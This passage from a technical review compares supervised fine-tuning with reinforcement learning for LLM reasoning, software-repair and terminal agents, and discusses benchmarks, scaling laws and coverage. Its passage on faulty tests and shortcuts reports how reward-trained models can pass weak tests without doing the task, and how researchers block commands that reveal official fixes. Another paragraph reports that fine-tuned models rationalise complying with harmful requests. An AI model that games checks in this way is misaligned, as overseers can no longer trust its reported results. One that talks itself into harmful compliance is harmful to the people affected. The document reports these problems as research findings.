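$$\text{reinforcement learning: }\ln\frac{1}{0.4}\approx0.92,\qquad \text{SFT on B: }\ln\frac{1}{0.1}\approx2.30$$

In theory, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would end up using only A, the more common successful method. The divergence would then be ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20, still about half that of SFT. If the teacher always used A, SFT would produce the same divergence. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how unusual the teacher's solutions are for the student.

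A model can lose earlier skills even when training changes it only slightly. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

### The conditions behind poor transfer from SFT

Ren and colleagues question whether poor transfer is inherent in SFT. They point out that Chu's team trained without long reasoning traces and Huan's team trained for only a few passes through the data. Other studies trained on solutions of uneven quality or used weak base models. Many also started from instruction-tuned models, which already have general skills, so a lower score could mean that the model forgot some of those skills, not that it failed to learn transferable ones.

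After one pass of training on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. This reproduced the earlier finding. Over eight passes, its scores in several domains outside mathematics first fell, then rose above the base model's. Its answers grew much longer at first, then shortened as the scores recovered.

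Longer training was not the only reason. With the number of updates fixed at 640 and the batch size at 32, eight passes through 2,560 examples with long solutions gave 59.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,480 such examples gave 46.8 percent. Clear overfitting appeared only with 16 passes and a high learning rate that did not fall over time.

The content of the examples mattered just as much. The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes. In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

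| Training examples | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, reasoning removed | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, solutions by people | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

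Training on long mathematical reasoning improved coding scores by 17.6 points and science scores by 19.2, although the training set contained neither subject. Training on Countdown, which uses only basic arithmetic, raised the AIME score by 27 points. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back to an earlier step. The effect required a capable base model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base made little progress or got worse after the same mathematical training.

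Training on the human solutions lowered every score in the table. This adds to the evidence from Du's experiment because the model trained on about 20,000 examples instead of 50. But the solutions were short, uneven in quality and sometimes missing steps, so the result does not show how well a model would learn from careful human reasoning at this scale.

These experiments weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise, but they do not show that imitation can produce the same transfer without reinforcement learning, because the teacher, Qwen3-32B, had been trained with reinforcement learning.

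### Why later tests still found forgetting

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions from Qwen3-32B, with much less favourable results. The model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and outperformed the reinforcement-trained models on GPQA Diamond, but it got worse at many other tasks. Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same solutions, got worse at every type of task outside mathematics.

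The length of training may account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues made 1.5 passes through 40,000 solutions with a batch size of 512, or about 117 updates. Ren and colleagues made 640 updates with a batch size of 256. The shorter run may have ended during the temporary decline seen in the longer one. The final scores alone are not enough to confirm this, because the two studies used different sets of tests and training examples.

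Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's wider losses to a mismatch with its teacher, which came from the Qwen family. But Gemma was also instruction-tuned, unlike Qwen3-14B-Base, so it had more existing skills to lose. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Ding and colleagues found strong gains outside mathematics from long SFT of a base model. SFT on R1's mathematics solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond by 30 points, to 57.0 percent. Reinforcement learning after this long SFT stage left the best score at about 57 percent. Reinforcement learning after only 360 SFT steps produced a larger gain, but the score reached only 51 percent, so a larger gain from reinforcement learning did not mean a better final model.

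A model whose reasoning transfers well can also lose another skill. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, long-reasoning SFT made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their responses often began with a warning, then gave a justification for answering, such as treating the request as educational. Such rationalisations appeared in 6.3 percent of the base model's responses, 31.0 percent after SFT on solutions without the long reasoning, and 67.3 percent after SFT with it. Both SFT datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so most of the increase seems to come from the long reasoning, which also improved the model's scores in coding and science.

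## The gap on tasks that need many actions

Mathematics and contest programming problems require one written answer. In an agentic task, a model takes a series of actions with tools and reads each result before choosing the next action. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, and reasoning models at first had only a small lead on it. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 42.0 percent and R1 at 49.2, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports 43.2 percent for R1-Zero. R1 fails 12 percent fewer tasks than V3, compared with 67 percent fewer on AIME 2024. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 45 percent is about 3 points, so the 1.2-point difference between V3 and R1-Zero could be due to chance.

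DeepSeek's researchers had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because, they explain, checking a repair takes too long. The scores therefore mostly show how far training on mathematics and contest programming carries over to repairs. V3 and R1 also worked inside Agentless, a program that takes the model through fixed stages, so neither had to plan its own sequence of actions.

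### What many actions do to each method

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a full software agent works. The model receives a bug report and a copy of the repository. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and then runs a command, edits a file or submits its repair. The environment returns the command's output, and the model continues for up to 150 turns. After it submits, hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. If any test fails, the attempt counts as a failure.

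For a model trained by imitation, the danger is that errors compound. One wrong edit can put the repository in a state that no demonstration contains, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. Let ε be the probability of such an error in each turn, and ρ the probability that the model recovers from it. If errors are independent and an unrecovered error ruins the attempt, the success rate over T turns is

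$$P(\text{success})=\big(1-\varepsilon(1-\rho)\big)^{T}$$

A model that makes an error in 1 percent of turns and never recovers succeeds in 82 percent of 20-turn tasks but only 37 percent of 100-turn tasks. If it recovers from half of its errors, it succeeds in 61 percent of 100-turn tasks. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice in the states that its own mistakes produce, so it should help most with recovery. A long mathematical answer can go wrong in a similar way, but the model can reread and correct its text, whereas a command may have deleted something the model needs.

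Song and colleagues found that success rates fall as the number of turns rises. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but harder bugs also take more turns, so the pattern alone doesn't show that errors compound. *SWE-Lego* (2026) points out that even successful trajectories, the recorded sequences of actions and results used as demonstrations, often contain mistakes. Copying these trajectories could teach the model to make the same mistakes, though it could also teach the model how to recover from them.

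Reinforcement learning has a different problem, which is that its rewards take a lot of computer time to obtain. Song's team drew 4 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step and allowed up to 90 minutes for each attempt, or as much as 192 hours of computer time per step. Small groups also waste more attempts. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 66 percent of groups of 4 attempts contain only failures or only successes and give GRPO no training signal. For the groups of 16 that DeepSeek used, the figure is 19 percent. Running many attempts at once can reduce the waiting time. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 parallel environments, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

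When the reward comes at the end, useful work can also go unrewarded. Early in Song's run, about 20 percent of attempts reached a limit before the model submitted anything, often because it kept writing and rerunning its own tests. About a quarter of these unfinished attempts contained a correct repair but received no reward, and training eventually collapsed. The solution was to submit the repair automatically and give it half the normal reward if it passed.

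### The same model after imitation and after reinforcement learning

Four studies give scores for both methods on software or terminal tasks, starting from the same model.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug fixes from GitHub. Their reward measured how closely the model's change matched the developer's, so they didn't have to run any code. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on solutions it had written using the real fixes as a guide, plus general coding and conversation data. In the test, each model received the right files and made a single edit, so the test measured repair skill without requiring a long sequence of actions.

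*Agent-RLVR* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with guidance on difficult tasks and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on attempts that had passed a check. The guided training used direct preference optimization on stored attempts, which is a weaker test of reinforcement learning than training on fresh attempts.

Song and colleagues began with SFT on about 60,000 examples from successful attempts by two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They then applied GRPO with rewards from the hidden tests.

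In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to work in a Linux terminal, where a task can take more than 300 tool calls. After a supervised stage, they ran PPO for three passes over 15,000 artificial tasks that did not overlap with the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The test has 89 tasks, such as finding and repairing a defect in a program's history.

The scores are percentages of tasks solved. In the first two rows, SFT and reinforcement learning are alternatives. In the other three, reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model.

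| Model and test | Start | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one edit on SWE-bench Verified | 5.4 | 29.6 | 34.8 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, SWE-bench Verified | 9.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | 57.8 | 61.4 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench Verified | – | 27.6 | 33.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 | +14.6 |

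The reinforcement-trained model scores higher in every row, but most of the leads are small. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points in each SWE-bench row. Among those rows, only Qwen3-4B's lead of 5.8 points reaches two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks. The lead on Terminal-Bench is 13 of 89 tasks, also about two standard errors.

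Llama-3.3-70B started with a low score mostly because only 12 percent of its edits were in the required format, against 96 percent after either kind of training. The 5.2-point difference between the two trained models is a better measure of repair skill. Wei and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning raised the model's strict MATH score from 63.2 to 73.7 percent, while SFT lowered it to 54.0. When they also accepted answers in another common format, the original model scored 70.9, the reinforcement-trained model 73.7 and the SFT model 71.7, so the drop after SFT came from formatting rather than weaker mathematics.

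Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained 55.2 points in total, 51.6 from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 3.6 from later reinforcement learning. The choice of demonstrations mattered as much as reinforcement learning. Dropping bugs that the teachers always or never solved raised the SFT score from 54.2 to 57.8, also a gain of 3.6 points.

The lead nearly disappears when each model gets eight attempts and a separately trained model picks one of the repairs. The SFT model then solves 70.2 percent of the tasks and the reinforcement-trained model 70.8 percent. This is similar to what Yue and colleagues found for mathematics, and it supports the view that reinforcement training mainly made solutions the model could already produce more likely. But because the repair is picked without running the hidden tests, the figures don't directly measure coverage, the share of tasks that at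 least one attempt solves.

Reinforcement learning also made the agent work longer. The SFT model took 94 turns on average and the reinforcement-trained model 111, with many more test runs and edits. Song and colleagues tried limits from 25 to 150 turns, and the reinforcement-trained model did better at every limit, so its lead does not depend on a high one. The researchers had removed every demonstration longer than 100 turns from the SFT model's training examples, which may have taught it to stop early.

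### When the reward is too sparse, or the start too weak

The largest gain in the table depended on the design of the reward. Yang and colleagues first rewarded only complete success, and the model never exceeded its supervised starting point. They then based the reward on how many checks an attempt passed. The tasks may have changed along with the reward, since one of their task collections supported only pass-or-fail scoring. Similarly, when Wei's team rewarded only exact copies of the developer's fix, the average reward stayed near zero, because one bug can have many valid repairs.

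A detailed reward isn't always necessary. DeepSWE, another agent, learned from a reward for verified completion alone, and Song's reward was nearly as simple. The model's existing ability probably matters more. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B without first training it on demonstrations of agentic work. The model solved 1.0 percent of a sample of 100 SWE-bench tasks and 1.9 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0. A moderate amount of SFT followed by reinforcement learning worked best, ahead of SFT alone.

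*SETA* (2026) got a better result from reinforcement learning alone with the same Qwen3-8B. Its model solved 10.7 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on average over eight runs, while the best run of the untrained model solved 3.6 percent. The two projects connected the model to the terminal through different software, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* notes that Qwen3-8B performs poorly with the software *OpenThoughts-Agent* used. A model that can barely operate its tools rarely earns a reward, even if it reasons well. *SETA* also cites an SFT model of the same size that scored 13.0 percent after training on more than 254,000 trajectories from a teacher. The two scores are close, given run-to-run deviations of 1.3 and 2.2 points.

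A model that already performs well has less to gain from reinforcement learning. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for intermediate steps as well as the outcome, to models that had already had extensive post-training. A 9-billion-parameter model gained 20.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 13.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 27-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 and 7.7 points on the same tests, reaching 84.2 and 77.3 percent. The larger model's small gain on SWE-bench Verified is probably due as much to the limits of the test as to those of the training, because few tasks were left to solve.

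### Websites and conversations

Experiments with web agents also usually begin with imitation. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) first trains models on 9,460 recorded trajectories, then uses 647 tasks for reinforcement learning and tests on 165 others. The tasks come from WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The test set, WebArena-Lite, is difficult for agents trained by imitation. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an SFT agent that completes 23.0 percent of its tasks.

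*DynaWeb* (2026) reports that its reinforcement-trained agent had the highest overall success rate on live websites and beat an agent fine-tuned on successful trajectories on most of the sites. In such comparisons, the reinforcement-trained agent often gets more experience as well as a different training rule. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), all the reinforcement-trained agents start from the same SFT models, and one then practises on the websites for six rounds, while the SFT agent trains only once on stored data. An agent fine-tuned repeatedly on its own successful attempts would be a fairer baseline. *Agent-RLVR* trained its SFT model on filtered attempts, and its gap was the smallest in the table.

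SFT does better than reinforcement training when the task is to write the correct tool call and the test examples come from the training dataset. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained six Qwen3 models on three public datasets, using SFT, GRPO, or SFT on half the data and GRPO on the other half. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the expected calls. On test examples from the training dataset, SFT was best in 15 of 18 cases. Averaged over the six models, it led GRPO by 4.6 points on one dataset, 3.5 on another and 0.4 on the third. On datasets the model had not trained on, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead over SFT was less than a point.

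An exact-match test suits SFT because there is one right call and the demonstration contains it. Errors also have little opportunity to compound, since the first dataset has only single-turn conversations and the correct response to 73 percent of the examples in the third is to call no tool. Laskar and colleagues did not equalise computation, and GRPO used substantially more per example.

Longer conversations leave more room for improvement, but the gains differ greatly between models. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four instruction-tuned models on tool use in live environments. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which includes requests with missing information or missing tools, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 18.8 to 29.0 percent. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.7 points, Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 and Granite-4.1-8B gained 0.1. These gains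 are relative to the starting models, and more SFT might have produced some of them too.

### Agents trained by imitation alone

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agents trained only to imitate other agents do about as well as agents of similar size that also had reinforcement learning. In a comparison from *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), OpenSWE-32B, trained only with SFT, has the highest score at 62.4 percent, one point above the reinforcement-trained agent of Song and colleagues. Another SFT agent, daVinci-Dev-32B, scores 56.1 percent, compared with 54.6 percent for FrogBoss-32B, which had both SFT and reinforcement learning.

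Two agents allow a closer comparison because both were built from Qwen3-32B and tested with the same agent software, OpenHands. *SWE-Lego*'s agent, trained only on successful trajectories of stronger agents, solves 52.6 percent of the tasks. DeepSWE, trained only with reinforcement learning, solves 42.2 percent, a difference of more than three standard errors. Imitation's lead also disappears when the agents may try repeatedly. With 16 attempts and a method for choosing among them, *SWE-Lego*'s agent scores 58.8 percent and DeepSWE scores 59.0 percent.

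These results strongly support the view that good demonstrations work as well as reinforcement learning. As in mathematics, though, the imitators depend on more capable teachers that have probably had reinforcement learning themselves. Without such a teacher, reinforcement learning could still bring a model level with many distilled agents in 2025. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that first imitated filtered attempts and then trained with more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It reached 39.0 percent, while five agents distilled from teachers scored between 20.6 and 40.2 percent.

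*Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses SFT and reinforcement learning for different parts of the problem. Its developers first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on separate skills, such as finding the faulty code and writing a fix, inside a fixed workflow. They then used SFT on only 5,000 public trajectories to teach it to act as an agent, and the model solved 48.6 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. It had scored 60.4 percent in the fixed workflow, but Song and colleagues list that result as the best of 40 attempts, so the lower score doesn't show that working as an agent made the model worse.

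### Faulty tests, agent software and shortcuts

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

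The faulty tests affect at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent. They make high scores hard to interpret, but they cannot make a large gap look small between two models that score in the middle of the range. If neither of Song's 32-billion-parameter models could pass any of the 82 affected tasks, the gap between them would be 4.3 points on the remaining tasks, compared with 3.6 on all 500. As with the mathematics tests, leaked tasks matter less when both models share a starting point.

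*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and the paper compares scores only within a version. In its tests of one model, scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by about a point from run to run, as much as OpenSWE-32B's lead over Song's agent.

Agent software changes scores by more than most of the gaps between training methods. MiniMax-M2.1 scores 74.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's software but 68.4 percent with the software that Song and colleagues used. For GLM-4.7, the scores are 73.8 and 66.2 percent. Wei and colleagues list results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6 to 53.0 percent with different software, although some of that range may come from different model versions. A comparison between two papers can therefore favour either method for reasons unrelated to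 training. The studies that test both methods with the same software avoid this problem.

A model can also pass the tests without doing the task. The repositories in SWE-bench come from real projects, and their history may contain the official fix, so Song and colleagues block the commands that display it. Yang's team discards training tasks whose tests are too weak to confirm the stated goal, because rewarding a model for passing such tests can teach it to pass them without achieving the goal. Reinforcement learning is more prone to this problem than supervised fine-tuning, because it reinforces any shortcut that earns the reward, while fine-tuning teaches only the shortcuts in its demonstrations. If the same shortcut works on the benchmark, the measured gap will be too wide. These precautions remove known shortcuts, but a model that found a new one would still appear more skilled.

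### Compared with mathematics

The measured gap is smaller in software repair than in mathematics. After SFT, reinforcement learning reduced failed tasks by about 8 percent for each of Song's two models. In DeepSeek's pipeline, the first reinforcement learning stage reduced failures on AIME 2024 by 37 percent. Yang's result on terminal tasks is closer to that mathematics result, with 29 percent fewer failures.

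The amount of SFT before reinforcement learning may explain this better than the kind of task does, since DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning stage followed very little SFT. Yang's supervised stage had added only 5.6 points, which left much to gain, while SFT had added more than 50 points to Song's larger model. The agentic results mostly compare reinforcement learning with imitation of very capable agents, so they don't show that it is less useful when a task needs many actions.

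Across the studies, the advantage of reinforcement learning grows with the number of actions. It is negative for single tool calls, 4 to 6 points for Song's software agents and 15 points for terminal tasks that can take hundreds of calls. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the studies also differ in their models, rewards and demonstrations. A better test would give the same SFT and reinforcement-trained models tasks of increasing length and similar difficulty per step. If compounding errors are the main reason for the gap, it should widen as the tasks get longer, at least until both models fail almost every time.

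There is also no agentic version of the comparison between R1-Zero and V3, which would train a large model on long tasks from rewards alone and compare it with an ordinary post-trained model. The closest experiments, including DeepSWE, used Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion parameters that had already been through post-training, and their results differed widely. Developers of large models have little reason to run this comparison, since combining SFT and reinforcement learning works well. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters that was trained on agent trajectories even before post-training. Its developers trained five specialists with reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and then used SFT to correct remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent software. The SFT took 8.6 days and the reinforcement learning took 4.7.

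## How the gap changes with model size and pretraining

Developers apply the same reinforcement learning recipe to models of several sizes and to each new generation of base models. With the recipe fixed, the gain depends on the starting model:

$$\Delta(N,T)=S\big(\text{RLVR}(M_{N,T})\big)-S\big(M_{N,T}\big)$$

M is a starting model with N parameters and T tokens of pretraining, and S is its test score. Δ is the gain over a supervised model if M has already been through SFT, but if M is a base model, Δ also includes improvements that SFT could have produced.

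Whether the gain rises or falls with N and T depends on how one measures it. In this invented example, one unit of compute is the amount the small model's reinforcement learning run uses.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain (points) | Errors removed | RL compute | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 20 | 10 | 11% | 1 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
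| Large | 80 | 92 | 12 | 60% | 12 | 1 |

The medium model gains the most points, the large one removes the largest share of its errors, and the small one gains the most per unit of compute. The large model could have gained at most 20 points on this test.

### DeepSeek's failures with small models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek first tried pure RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning to reach correct answers. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters later made substantial gains. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that how well reinforcement learning from a base model works depends heavily on the model's capacity.

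Later results do not fit a simple size threshold. DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2-Math-7B beat the instruction-tuned version by about 14 points. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which Xiaomi trained by reinforcement learning from its own 7-billion-parameter base model. It scored 56.4 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B. A 9-point lead on 30 problems could be chance, but the smaller model clearly did not fail. Scores that developers report themselves need some caution. The survey lists Oat-Zero at 43.3 percent on the same test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.0.

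Pretraining and the training recipe may explain DeepSeek's early failures as well as model size does. The 32-billion-parameter model came from Alibaba and the two largest from DeepSeek, so pretraining changed along with size. The recipe can also matter when size is fixed. In *DAPO*, Qwen2.5-32B reached 30 percent on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO and 50 percent with the full set of improvements.

### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

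Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, changed the size and kept the recipe the same. They applied GRPO to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems in order of difficulty. They ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 other problems from the same collection. Their formula relates the error rate L, the share of problems a model gets wrong, to RL compute C:

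$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

E(N) sets the overall level of a model's errors, and k(N) sets how fast they fall as compute increases. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). In very large models, k approaches a limit, K_max, and it reaches half that limit at model size N₀. The middle columns below are calculated from one fit for the base models, which gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. The last column comes from a second formula that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30 percent of each run.

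| Parameters | k | Errors removed by ten times the compute | Estimated maximum gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | – |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 19 |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 25 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 31 |

Training removes a larger share of errors in larger models, but the advantage of size levels off. Under this fit, even an infinitely large model would make only 27 percent fewer errors with ten times the compute. The maximum gain in points is about the same at 32 and 72 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model scores higher than the 72-billion one because each of its training steps uses less than half as much compute, so it can train for more steps.

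Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same formula with a lower limit. Increasing compute tenfold removes about 16 percent of errors for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 21 percent for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference must come from something else, probably their earlier training.

The evidence for the levelling-off depends heavily on one model, because Qwen2.5 has no version above 72 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, less than half of what R1 used on average for contest problems. If large models make better use of long reasoning, as DeepSeek's experience suggests, this limit would hide part of their advantage. The gains were mostly in mathematics. Scores on programming and science hardly changed, and the 14-billion-parameter models got worse at logic puzzles.

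The number of different problems mattered less than the total amount of training. With that total fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, though 100 repetitions caused overfitting.

A side comparison with Qwen3 gives weak evidence that reinforcement learning overtakes imitation as models grow. The reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 21.6 percent, far below the 41.8 percent of Qwen3-4B, which learned by distillation. At 14 billion parameters, the reinforcement-trained model scored 48.8 percent and the distilled Qwen3-14B scored 38.8 percent. However, Qwen3-14B is unlikely to be worse at mathematics than Qwen3-4B, and the length limit may have cut off its answers.

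### What more pretraining adds

Size and pretraining are hard to separate in commercial models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, separated them by training small language models to play chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, GRPO trained them on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. The reinforcement learning runs covered 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, with four sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters. Every run began from an SFT model, so the gains are relative to a supervised model.

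For intermediate puzzles, Shen and colleagues describe the single-attempt score R as

$$R=f(L_{\text{pt}})+g(N,T)\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

L_pt is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The function f gives the score after a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase in that compute.

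Better-pretrained models start with higher scores and also learn faster during reinforcement learning. Models with a lower loss after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest amount. The gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and only weakly with model size. On easy puzzles, though, the strongest models were close to a perfect score and their measured gains shrank.

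This affects how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weakly pretrained model, did not help, even though it left more compute for reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. When models had 16 attempts, however, reinforcement learning added little for the larger ones, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute.

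Chess also let the researchers see how training changed the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. Uniform sharpening, which Karan and Du's power sampling aims for, described the new probabilities only moderately well. These results do not fit the simplest form of the view that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely, although every move that training promoted had some probability beforehand.

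Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in mathematics. They applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, each pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher final scores. They tested only one model size, and DeepSeek-V3-Base is more than 600 times as large, so the numbers may not carry over to leading models.

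### The coverage argument

Better pretraining can raise both the starting score and the gain because GRPO learns only from groups that include both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a mix in a group of 16 is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$$

If a model solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time, a group of 16 sampled answers has a 1.6 percent chance of including a correct one. That chance is 15 percent at a 1 percent success rate and 81 percent at a 10 percent success rate. If more pretraining lifts a hard problem's success rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the single-attempt score barely changes, but reinforcement learning gets about nine times as many useful groups from the same number of answers.

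The effect reverses on easy problems. At a success rate of 99 percent, again only 15 percent of groups are useful, and the model can gain at most one percentage point. On a fixed test, the gain in points should therefore rise at first as starting models improve, then fall as they approach a perfect score. Developers can delay the fall by moving to harder problems.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a precise version of the condition. Let π be a source of answers and π̂ the pretrained model. They define the coverage profile as

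$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

In this formula, N is the number of attempts, not parameters. The profile is the probability that an answer drawn from the source is at least N times less likely under the model than under the source. A low value is good because it means the model seldom misses what the source would write. If the source gives a solution 10 percent of the time and the model gives it 0.01 percent of the time, the ratio is 1,000, so the model misses that solution at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

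Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They do not prove the same for GRPO, but write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary there, though this is less well understood.

They also show that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage, because the loss is an average while success over many attempts depends on rare good answers. On a graph-reasoning task, their models' average fit to the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Shen and colleagues found a close relationship between loss and final score, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used chess models that all learned from the same kind of data and measured single attempts after reinforcement learning. Loss may be reliable for ranking such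 similar models but not for ranking models that learned from different data.

The argument holds even if the starting model produces only partially successful solutions, which were enough to start training in Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment.

### How much a model must know beforehand

The content of commercial pretraining data is largely unknown, so it is hard to tell which skills a base model already has. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

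On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, where the model still succeeded occasionally. Both sides of the dispute over coverage can find support in these results, because reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely on familiar problems and added solutions on harder ones, as long as the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

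A second experiment tested how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to that setting. Problems in the two settings used the same arithmetic but different stories, such as a zoo and a school. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer. With 1 percent, in the form of two-operation problems, the model could solve problems with as many as 20 operations in that setting after reinforcement learning.

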